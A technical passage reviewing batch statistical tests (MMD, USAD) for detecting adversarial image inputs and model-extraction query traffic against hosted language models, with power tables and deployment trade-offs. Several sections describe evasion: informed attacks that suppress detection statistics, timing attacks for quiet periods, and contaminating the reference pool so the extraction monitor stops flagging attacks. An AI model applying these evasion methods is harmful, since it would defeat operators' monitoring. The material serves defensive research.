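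Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, studied how attacks move the features of 48 small networks trained on MNIST. Among the adversarially trained networks, features moved furthest in those that lost the least accuracy under the attack used in their training. But that attack was weak. It lowered an undefended network's accuracy by only 5.5 points, compared with 23.2 for FGSM at the same nominal budget. The results suggest that how far features move is a poor predictor of how many errors an attack causes. The study did not measure spread or noise response, so it is not evidence for or against USAD.

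### Variance discrepancy

The first of USAD's two statistics is the variance discrepancy (VD), the squared difference between the two spreads:

VD(P, Q) = (V_P − V_Q)².

The defender estimates each spread by averaging the similarity over all pairs within a set, then sets the threshold with a permutation test.

The earlier four-point example shows how VD and MMD can give different results. The reference set is again {0, 1}, and the kernel is exp(−(a − b)²/2). One batch has the same spread as the reference set but a different centre, and the other has the same centre but a wider spread.

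| Batch | Reference spread | Batch spread | VD | MMD² estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {3, 4} | 0.393 | 0.393 | 0 | 1.13 |
| {−1, 2} | 0.393 | 0.989 | 0.35 | −0.12 |

VD misses the first batch completely, and no amount of data would change that. For the second batch, the MMD² estimate is negative, so it gives no sign of a difference. More data would correct this, because the true MMD² is 0.57 if each distribution picks its two numbers with equal probability.

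VD reduces all the variation in the features to a single number. Makigusa (2020), in *Two-sample test based on maximum variance discrepancy*, proposed a fuller test that also compares the directions in which the data vary. Zhou and colleagues compared the two on CIFAR-10 with 50 images in each set. VD had more power against all four attacks tested, including FGSM (0.957 compared with 0.522) and PGD (0.597 compared with 0.455), probably because Makigusa's test has more to estimate from the same 50 images.

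VD's power also depends very little on the kernel's bandwidth, staying between 0.776 and 0.778 as the team varied the bandwidth by a factor of 16. With a wide Gaussian kernel, the spread is roughly proportional to the ordinary variance of the features, and a permutation test gives the same result whatever the constant is.

### Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy

The second statistic, the perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD), measures how the classifier's features respond to noise. Like EPS, it uses many noisy copies of each input, but it needs no diffusion model. It works as follows:

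1. Make K copies of an input x and add fresh Gaussian noise to each. The experiments use 200 copies and a standard deviation of 1/255, or one brightness level.
2. Compute the semantic features f₁, …, f_K of the copies. The team first reduces the number of features with principal component analysis.
3. Compute the covariance matrix of these features, Σₓ = [1/(K − 1)] Σₖ (fₖ − f̄)(fₖ − f̄)ᵀ, where f̄ is their average.
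4. Do the same for every input in the reference set and the batch, so that each input has its own matrix.
5. Score the similarity of two matrices with a Gaussian kernel, ρ(Σₓ, Σ_y) = exp(−‖Σₓ − Σ_y‖²/b²), where the norm treats each matrix as a long list of numbers. A variant takes the logarithm of the matrices first.
6. Use ρ to compute the MMD² estimate between the two sets of matrices.

The diagonal of Σₓ measures how much each feature varies under noise, and the other entries measure how pairs of features vary together. If the noise is small enough for the features to respond almost linearly, the matrix depends on how steeply the features change around x and hardly at all on their values at x. Doubling the steepness quadruples every entry.

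PCD is itself an MMD test, so USAD doesn't abandon MMD. It applies MMD to a different description of each input.

The team expected a difference because adversarial examples tend to lie close to the boundaries between classes, where small changes matter more. To check that the two statistics respond to different things, they built a classifier with two input coordinates and a straight boundary. When they increased the batch's spread at a fixed distance from the boundary, VD rose from 0.004 to 0.218 and PCD stayed at zero. When they moved the batch closer to the boundary, from a distance of 0.50 to 0.02, without changing its spread, PCD rose from zero to 1.64 and VD stayed near 0.003.

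On CIFAR-10, PCD tended to detect real attacks more easily when they left images closer to a boundary, but the team compared the attacks with one another and not with clean images. Roth and colleagues had found that their adversarial images were slightly farther from the nearest boundary than clean ones. PCD can still work in that case because it detects any difference in noise response, including unusual stability.

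### Combining the two

USAD puts VD and PCD into a vector t and computes

T = tᵀ C⁻¹ t,

where C is the covariance matrix of VD and PCD on clean data. The defender estimates C by repeatedly drawing two separate clean sets, the size of the reference set and the batch, and computing both statistics each time.

Dividing by C puts the statistics on a common scale and adjusts for any overlap between them. Let a and b be VD and PCD divided by their standard deviations on clean data, and let r be their correlation. Then

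T = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²).

Suppose a and b are both 3. If the statistics are uncorrelated, T is 18. If their correlation is 0.8, T is 10, because the second statistic partly repeats the first. In experiments with PGD, this weighting gave slightly more power than adding the two standardised statistics: 0.797 compared with 0.752 at a budget of 1/255, and 0.779 compared with 0.755 at 2/255. VD alone had power of 0.769 and 0.777 at these budgets, so PCD added little against these attacks.

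Zhou and colleagues prove that USAD's false-alarm rate stays at or below α for any batch size, as in other permutation tests. They also prove that its power approaches 1 as both sets grow, provided that C does not become nearly singular and that the clean and incoming distributions differ in their spread or in the average embedding of their noise covariances. The evidence that attacks cause such a difference, and that USAD beats MMD in small samples, comes from experiments rather than from these theorems.

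The false-alarm guarantee also requires C to be estimated from clean images that aren't used in the test. With a reference set of 100 and a batch of 50, this takes a separate pool of at least 150 clean images.

### MMD tests with several kernels

A defender who wants more power from small batches could also keep MMD and combine several kernels. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya (2023), in *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests*, report that this improves power over single-kernel tests for a range of differences. Three such tests serve as baselines for USAD:

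- MMDAgg, from Schrab, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *MMD Aggregated Two-Sample Test*, runs a test for each kernel at a stricter level and rejects if any of them rejects.
- MMD-FUSE, from Biggs, Schrab and Gretton (2023), takes a weighted soft maximum of the normalised MMD values, so the kernels that give the largest values count most.
- MMD-DUAL, from Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *DUAL*, trains its kernels and combines them with the same kind of covariance weighting that USAD later adopted.

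Using more kernels doesn't always help. In the DUAL experiments on artificial data, some random sets of five kernels had more power than the full set of twenty. Pairing a strong kernel with a similar one helped less than pairing it with a slightly weaker one that responded to other aspects of the data. Pairing it with a very weak kernel gave the worst results, however different the two were.

MMD-DUAL therefore splits the data and uses one part to train kernels that are informative and different from one another. It runs the test on the other part, using only the components of the statistic whose signs match those from training. If the two distributions are equal, each component passes this check about half the time, which roughly halves the rejection threshold. If they differ, the components that carry a real signal pass more often as the samples grow.

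### Power with 10 to 50 images

The main comparison uses CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 and PGD images with a budget of 4/255. Every image in the batch is adversarial and fools the classifier. The table gives the power of each test over 1,000 repetitions.

| Test | 10 images | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | 0.292 | 0.486 | 0.650 | 0.756 | 0.832 |
| MMDAgg | 0.342 | 0.476 | 0.632 | 0.816 | 0.912 |
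| MMD-FUSE | 0.524 | 0.892 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| MMD-DUAL | 0.752 | 0.978 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| PCD | 0.486 | 0.828 | 0.958 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| VD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| USAD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

USAD detects every batch, even at ten images per batch, but so does VD alone. PCD has less power than MMD-DUAL until both reach 1.000, so the improvement over MMD in this experiment comes entirely from measuring spread.

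In the table, SAMMD detects 49% of 20-image batches and MMD-DUAL detects 98%, although both are MMD tests. This gap weakens Zhou and colleagues' suggestion that the choice of kernel is not the main reason MMD struggles with small batches. The multi-kernel tests were also at a disadvantage, because the team limited each of them to two kernels to match USAD's two statistics. In the DUAL paper, Zhou and colleagues describe about ten as reasonable. VD's advantage is much clearer with ten images, and on mixed batches, where it loses power more slowly than any of the MMD tests.

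Detection is much harder when the attack changes each pixel by at most one brightness level. With batches of 50 CIFAR-10 images, USAD's power at this budget ranged from 0.219 for BIM to 0.810 for FGSM. Small differences between tests at low budgets don't mean much, because the paper's figures vary between experiments. For PGD at 2/255 and batches of 50, USAD's power was 0.925 in one experiment and 0.779 in another. That gap is far too large to be chance over 1,000 repetitions, so the set-ups probably differed.

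### ImageNet, other networks and running time

On ImageNet, the two statistics complement each other better. The table gives the power with a ResNet-50 and all-adversarial batches of 50.

| Test and budget | AutoAttack | BIM | C&W | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD, 4/255 | 0.953 | 0.467 | 0.491 | 0.402 | 0.450 |
| VD, 4/255 | 1.000 | 0.940 | 1.000 | 0.516 | 0.919 |
| PCD, 4/255 | 1.000 | 0.953 | 0.989 | 0.931 | 0.939 |
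| USAD, 4/255 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 0.966 | 0.994 |
| USAD, 1/255 | 0.748 | 0.196 | 0.640 | 0.135 | 0.217 |

VD detects only about half of the FGSM batches at 4/255, but PCD detects most of them. All the adversarial batches for each attack came from the same 500 altered images, so repeating the test 1,000 times doesn't show how much the results would vary with other images.

A vision transformer, an image classifier with a very different design from a ResNet, gave a more extreme example. VD's power against FGSM peaked at 0.811 at a budget of 3/255 and fell to 0.643 at 8/255. A larger perturbation doesn't necessarily spread the features further, because it may push many images towards the same wrong region. PCD and USAD both detected every FGSM batch at every budget.

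USAD also worked when the attacker had targeted a different classifier. It used features from a ResNet-18 and detected every batch of images made against two wider ResNets and a Swin transformer, for all five attacks at 4/255. SAMMD's power on the same batches ranged from 0.193 to 0.792.

PCD accounts for most of the computing time. These are the times for one test with 50 reference images and a batch of 50:

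| Dataset | VD | SAMMD | PCD | USAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.016 s | 0.024 s | 0.117 s | 0.132 s |
| ImageNet | 0.015 s | 0.097 s | 0.759 s | 0.772 s |

With 200 noisy copies of each of 100 images, PCD has to compute features 20,000 times. A defender can prepare the reference images in advance, which the team says would at least halve the time, or use fewer copies. For batches of ten CIFAR-10 images, PCD's power was 0.500 with 100 copies and 0.498 with 200, but fell to 0.348 with 50. Even without these changes, USAD takes about 15 milliseconds per ImageNet image, far less than EPS-AD.

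### Attackers who know about USAD

Zhou and colleagues also tested PGD attacks designed to both fool the classifier and lower the detection statistic. Each row of the next table shows an attack aimed at that row's statistic, on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4/255.

| Test | Ordinary PGD, 10 images | Informed attack, 10 images | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VD | 1.000 | 0.186 | 0.326 | 0.614 |
| PCD | 0.486 | 0.388 | 0.714 | 0.914 |
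| USAD | 1.000 | 0.818 | 0.998 | 1.000 |

VD is the strongest statistic against ordinary attacks but also the easiest to evade, because an attacker only has to bring the batch's average similarity close to its clean value. To evade PCD, an attacker has to match a whole set of noise responses, and can't easily make features stable while also pushing images into the wrong class.

Combining the statistics helps because the same images have to pass both checks. If VD and PCD caught batches independently at the rates in the table, at least one of them would catch about 50% of the ten-image batches. USAD catches 82%, which suggests that suppressing both signals at once is harder than suppressing either one alone.

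The attack may also have been too weak to show this reliably. It takes five steps, and its objective is the summed classification loss of all the images minus the detection statistic, with no adjustable weight. VD can't exceed 1, while one badly misclassified image can add several units to the loss, so evading VD contributes little to the objective. USAD's statistic can be much larger because it divides by the small variances seen on clean data. The rows therefore compare attacks that were optimized for evasion to different degrees.

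A second experiment used a C&W attack with 200 steps that also tried to keep the changes small. The average change had a Euclidean length of 0.072, or about a third of a brightness level per colour value. USAD detected 44.8% of batches of 50 images, and PCD alone detected 41.5%. Perturbation Forgery, the detector by Wang and colleagues, detected none of the images, but it judged each one separately, while USAD had 50 images for each decision. Kaya and colleagues varied the weight on evasion in their attack on SAMMD. Neither experiment here did so, and a determined attacker could probably evade detection more often.

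An attacker could also evade USAD by moving the features without changing their spread or their response to noise, as with the batch {3, 4} in the earlier example. USAD would then have no more power than chance. Adding MMD as a third statistic would cover this case, but in tests it reduced power against ordinary PGD from 0.769 to 0.611 at a budget of 1/255 and from 0.775 to 0.697 at 2/255.

### Ranking the inputs in a flagged batch

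VD and PCD are both built from averages, so a defender can divide each one into contributions from the individual inputs. For VD, let uⱼ be 1 minus the average similarity between input j and the rest of the batch. The average of these values is the batch's spread V_Y. The contribution of input j is

(V_Y − V_X)(uⱼ − V_X) / m,

where V_X is the reference set's spread and m is the number of inputs in the batch. These contributions add up exactly to VD. If the batch is more spread out than the reference set, the inputs least like the rest of the batch rank highest. If it is less spread out, the order reverses.

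For PCD, an input ranks high if its noise response is unlike those of the reference images but similar to those of other inputs in the batch. Zhou and colleagues suggest combining the two sets of contributions with USAD's weights and examining the highest-ranked inputs first.

A high contribution doesn't mean that an input is adversarial. Take the reference set {0, 1} and the batch {0, 1, 5}, with the same kernel as before. The reference spread is 0.393, the batch spread is 0.798 and VD is 0.164. The contributions are:

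| Input | Average similarity to the rest | uⱼ | Contribution to VD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.303 | 0.697 | 0.041 |
| 1 | 0.303 | 0.697 | 0.041 |
| 5 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.082 |

The unusual value, 5, ranks first but accounts for only half of the total. The other half comes from two numbers that also appear in the reference set, because the 5 lowers their average similarity to the rest of the batch. A clean photograph of a truck in a batch of cats would also rank high, because VD calculates each input's contribution by comparing it only with its own batch.

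The false-alarm guarantee doesn't extend to this ranking, and Zhou and colleagues report no experiment on how often the top-ranked inputs are adversarial.

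## Where a batch verdict is enough

Rejecting a whole batch wastes little when all its inputs come from one source that the defender has to trust or reject as a whole. The same is true when an alarm leads to further checks instead of deletion.

### Vetting a supplier of data

Gao and colleagues describe two cases of the first kind, both involving a model of a factory's risk level. In one, an AI provider hires annotators to collect labelled training data for a client. A competitor conspires with some of the annotators to add adversarial examples. The model is then less accurate on clean data, and the provider loses its client. In the other, the client hires annotators to collect test data for comparing several providers. A dishonest provider gets some of them to add adversarial examples that only its model was trained on, so that its model scores higher than better ones. In both cases, Gao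 and colleagues suggest using the MMD test to find reliable annotators.

A batch verdict is enough when the provider is deciding whether to trust an annotator. If an annotator planted 200 adversarial examples among 1,000 inputs, the provider has little reason to trust the other 800, so discarding them is a smaller loss than if they came from other people. Testing each annotator separately also keeps a dishonest annotator's inputs in the same batch. Since nobody is waiting for an answer, a batch can hold hundreds or thousands of inputs.

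The test compares only the inputs, so it would miss an annotator who left the images alone and gave them false labels. It could also reject an honest annotator who photographed the factory at night when the reference images all show it by day.

Testing many people also leads to false accusations. If 40 honest annotators are each tested at α = 0.05, two of them will fail on average. Dividing α by 40 keeps the chance of accusing anyone falsely at or below 5%, but a failing result then requires a p-value of 0.00125 or less. This takes at least 799 shuffles per test and reduces power.

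Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues similarly propose using DAD to clean a client's data before fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model to a new task. The reference set has to come from the new task. If a hospital adapts an ImageNet classifier to chest X-rays, every batch of X-rays will look nothing like ImageNet, so the hospital needs some X-rays it already trusts. Zhou and colleagues suggest batch tests for large training pipelines, where a coordinated attacker might contaminate entire batches from one outside supplier.

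### Alarms that trigger a check

Zhou and colleagues see the batch test as a monitor for a running service. When it flags a window of recent inputs, the operator can slow down the sender, switch on a defence that needs more compute, or ask a reviewer to look at the inputs. The reviewer probably won't see the perturbation, but can see when the classifier has labelled a truck as a cat.

This arrangement can save a lot of computation. EPS-AD takes about 2.4 seconds per ImageNet image and USAD about 0.015. If USAD screened all traffic and EPS-AD examined only flagged batches, the average time would be about 0.14 seconds per image, assuming USAD flagged 5% of clean batches. This is a rough estimate because the timings come from different hardware. The arrangement is also less secure than running EPS-AD on all traffic, because an attacker who can evade USAD doesn't have to evade EPS-AD.

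### Waiting for a batch to fill

If the service holds back its answers until the test is done, users have to wait. When inputs arrive evenly at two a second, the first input in a batch of 50 waits about 25 seconds for the batch to fill, and the average wait is about 12 seconds, not counting computing time. At 200 inputs a second the batch fills in a quarter of a second, and at one a minute it takes 50 minutes.

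Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues propose holding inputs in a queue and using smaller batches when traffic is slow. At two inputs a second, a batch of ten fills in five seconds. But in the USAD experiments, SAMMD detected only 29% of all-adversarial batches of ten, compared with 83% of batches of 50. An attacker who knew the rule could send adversarial inputs at quiet times, when the test is weakest. DAD, whose threshold is fixed, would also need a separate threshold for each batch size.

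Grouping inputs by sender, which helps detection, makes the wait longer because each sender has to fill a batch alone.

The service can avoid the delay by answering at once and testing afterwards. The alarm then comes after the classifier has acted on the adversarial inputs, which is too late for a system that unlocks doors but early enough for attacks that need many inputs to do damage.

### Detecting attempts to copy a language model

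Model extraction is an attack of that kind. The attacker sends many queries to a hosted model and trains a substitute on its answers. These queries are not adversarial examples, since none of them has to fool the model and each can be an ordinary question. In June 2026, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks in Large Language Model API Traffic*, used MMD to detect the attack from the queries alone. Their detector works like this:

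1. Convert each query into a list of numbers, called an embedding, with a sentence encoder that places queries of similar meaning close together.
2. Collect a window of 1,500 incoming queries.
3. Draw 20 batches of 1,500 from a pool of past benign queries, meaning queries from legitimate use.
4. Compute the unbiased MMD² estimate between the window and each batch, and average the 20 results. The kernel is the average of four Gaussian kernels with different bandwidths.
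5. Flag the window if the average exceeds a threshold, set in advance by computing MMD² for 1,000 pairs of benign batches and taking the 95th percentile.

The team evaluated the detector on 14 pairs of attack and benign query sets, using four published kinds of extraction attack. One kind generates medical questions, which the team compared with medicine-related queries from real ChatGPT conversations. Another puts questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, into a fixed template, and the benign queries are plain questions from the same dataset. The other two build queries from Wikipedia text, and the benign queries come from datasets such as film reviews and news. For each pair, the team tested 50 benign windows and 50 windows at each share of attack queries, and repeated everything with three random seeds.

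They compared MMD with six earlier detectors, which they adapted to give one verdict per window. The table shows the percentage of windows flagged.

| Detector | What it measures | Benign | 5% attack | 10% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | distance between distributions | 0.3 | 59.0 | 93.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mahalanobis | average distance from the centre of benign queries | 14.2 | 70.5 | 83.2 | 91.9 | 99.0 | 100 |
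| DATE | average anomaly score of the text | 12.5 | 39.7 | 56.7 | 86.1 | 95.0 | 99.3 |
| SEAT | share of very similar query pairs | 13.6 | 31.7 | 64.5 | 93.2 | 97.9 | 100 |
| Pseudo-class energy | distance from clusters of benign queries | 14.3 | 54.0 | 66.7 | 74.5 | 78.8 | 78.6 |
| CAP | how much of the embedding space the queries cover | 16.8 | 26.4 | 34.8 | 61.9 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| PRADA | distances between nearest neighbours | 7.3 | 18.9 | 25.4 | 58.2 | 66.3 | 77.8 |

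MMD has by far the fewest false alarms. Only the Mahalanobis detector catches more of the windows with 5% attack queries, but it also flags 14% of benign windows.

MMD flagged only 0.3% of benign windows, although a 95th-percentile threshold should flag about 5%. The likely reason is a mismatch between steps 4 and 5. The threshold comes from single comparisons, but the score is an average of 20, which varies less and rarely reaches the top 5% of single values. When the team used one comparison per window, the false-alarm rate was 5.3%. Calibrating the threshold with averages too would lower it, bring false alarms closer to 5% and catch more diluted attacks. In a test on five of the pairs, moving the threshold to the 90th percentile raised detection at a 5% attack share from 74.4% to 83.6%, with false alarms at 1.6%.

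Detection also varied widely between pairs around the 59.0% average. When 75 of 1,500 queries (5%) were attacks, MMD flagged every window for two pairs but only 4% of windows for two others, in which the attacker sent Wikipedia-derived queries to a question-answering service. For another pair, detection rose from 11% to 100% when the attack share doubled to 10%. Such a steep rise is plausible because doubling the share quadruples MMD².

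Detection requires large windows. On the same five pairs, windows of 100 queries caught 1.2% of attacks at a 5% share and 4.8% at a 10% share, while windows of 1,500 caught 74.4% and 93.6%. At two queries a second, a window of 1,500 takes 12.5 minutes to fill. That delay matters little if the attacker needs many thousands of answers, but an attacker using one account at one query a minute would take 25 hours to fill the window.

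The false-alarm rate would probably be higher in a real service. Liu, Guo and Dong drew their benign windows at random from the same dataset as the reference pool, so the benign traffic never changed over time. Random draws also don't resemble a single account's traffic. A lawyer's last 1,500 queries, for example, would differ from the general pool even without an attack. The results therefore support monitoring pooled traffic better than monitoring individual users. The researchers recommend human review before a service acts against anyone, and a way for users to appeal.

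They also tried an attacker who chose queries that looked more like benign ones, using film reviews as the benign data. Detection fell from 84% to 70% at a 5% attack share, and stayed at 100% at shares of 10% or more. The copied model's accuracy fell from 76% to 67%, on a task where guessing gives about 50%. In this case evasion made the copy much less accurate and did little to avoid detection, but the team acknowledges that stronger attackers could paraphrase their queries or optimise over a larger set.

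### False alarms from repeated tests

False alarms add up when a monitor runs all day. A monitor that tests 1,000 clean windows a day at α = 0.05 would raise about 50 false alarms, which would take more than eight hours to review at ten minutes each. A service that receives two inputs a second and tests them in batches of 50 has 3,456 windows a day and would get about 173 false alarms. Lowering α to 0.001 would cut the 50 false alarms to about one, but each test would need at least 999 shuffles, and the monitor would miss more attacks.

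Overlapping windows produce false alarms in clusters. In the earlier example, with a window of 50 that advances ten inputs at a time, neighbouring windows share 40 inputs. There are five times as many windows as there would be without overlap, so there are five times as many false alarms on average. If the test statistic behaved like an average of normally distributed scores, a clean window that follows a false alarm would have about a 50% chance of setting off another, instead of 5%. Several alarms in a row are therefore much weaker evidence of an attack than they appear.

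An operator could wait for two consecutive alarms from windows that share no inputs. If the tests were independent, this would happen by chance about 2.5 times in 1,000 clean windows. But the windows usually share a reference set, and a slightly unusual set makes every clean window more likely to fail. Drawing a fresh reference set from a large clean pool for each test reduces this dependence.

### Harmless changes and the reference set

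These counts assume that clean inputs keep the same distribution as the reference set. A harmless change, such as a new camera or a new group of users, can raise the alarm rate for as long as it lasts.

Zhou and colleagues measured this effect for the two statistics in USAD. They used CIFAR-10 images as the reference and clean images from CIFAR-10.1, a later collection built to match CIFAR-10, as the harmless change. They tested 100 batches of 50 images against each of 30 reference sets of 100 images. The noise-response statistic flagged 7.77% of the clean CIFAR-10.1 batches, and the spread statistic flagged 9.75%. Both flagged every batch of PGD images with a budget of 4/255. At 1,000 windows a day, even this mild change would raise daily false alarms from about 50 to between 78 and 98.

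The harmless change to CIFAR-10.1 was much smaller than the adversarial one, so a higher threshold could separate them. When the team set the threshold to flag only 1% of CIFAR-10.1 batches, the noise-response statistic detected 99.57% of the PGD batches and the spread statistic detected 99.93%. They suggest replacing the null hypothesis of equal distributions with one that allows a small, acceptable difference, but have not yet developed a formal test for this.

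This was an easy case, since every image in the attacked batches was adversarial. A tolerance wide enough for harmless changes could let through a batch that mixes adversarial images with clean ones. The defender also needs examples of the harmless change to set the tolerance, and can't use CIFAR-10.1 to predict the effect of a new camera. A test of strict equality is more likely to reject harmless batches as they get larger, because small differences become easier to detect.

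The obvious remedy is to keep adding recent inputs to the reference set, but this gives an attacker a way in. Liu, Guo and Dong mixed attack queries into their benign pool, recalculated the threshold and measured how many windows the detector flagged:

| Attack queries in the reference pool | Benign windows flagged | Windows with 5% attack queries | Windows with 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
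| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

When the reference pool was 5% contaminated, the detector flagged most benign windows but almost no windows with 5% attack queries, because those windows now matched the pool. The team recommends starting from trusted data, controlling what enters the pool, and recalibrating regularly on recent benign traffic.

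For images, the defender can check new reference data by having people label a sample and comparing their labels with the classifier's. If the classifier normally gets 5% of clean images wrong, it should make about 10 mistakes on a sample of 200 clean images. If 10% of the sample were successful adversarial examples, it would make about 29. If only 1% were, it would make about 12, which is too close to 10 for the defender to notice.
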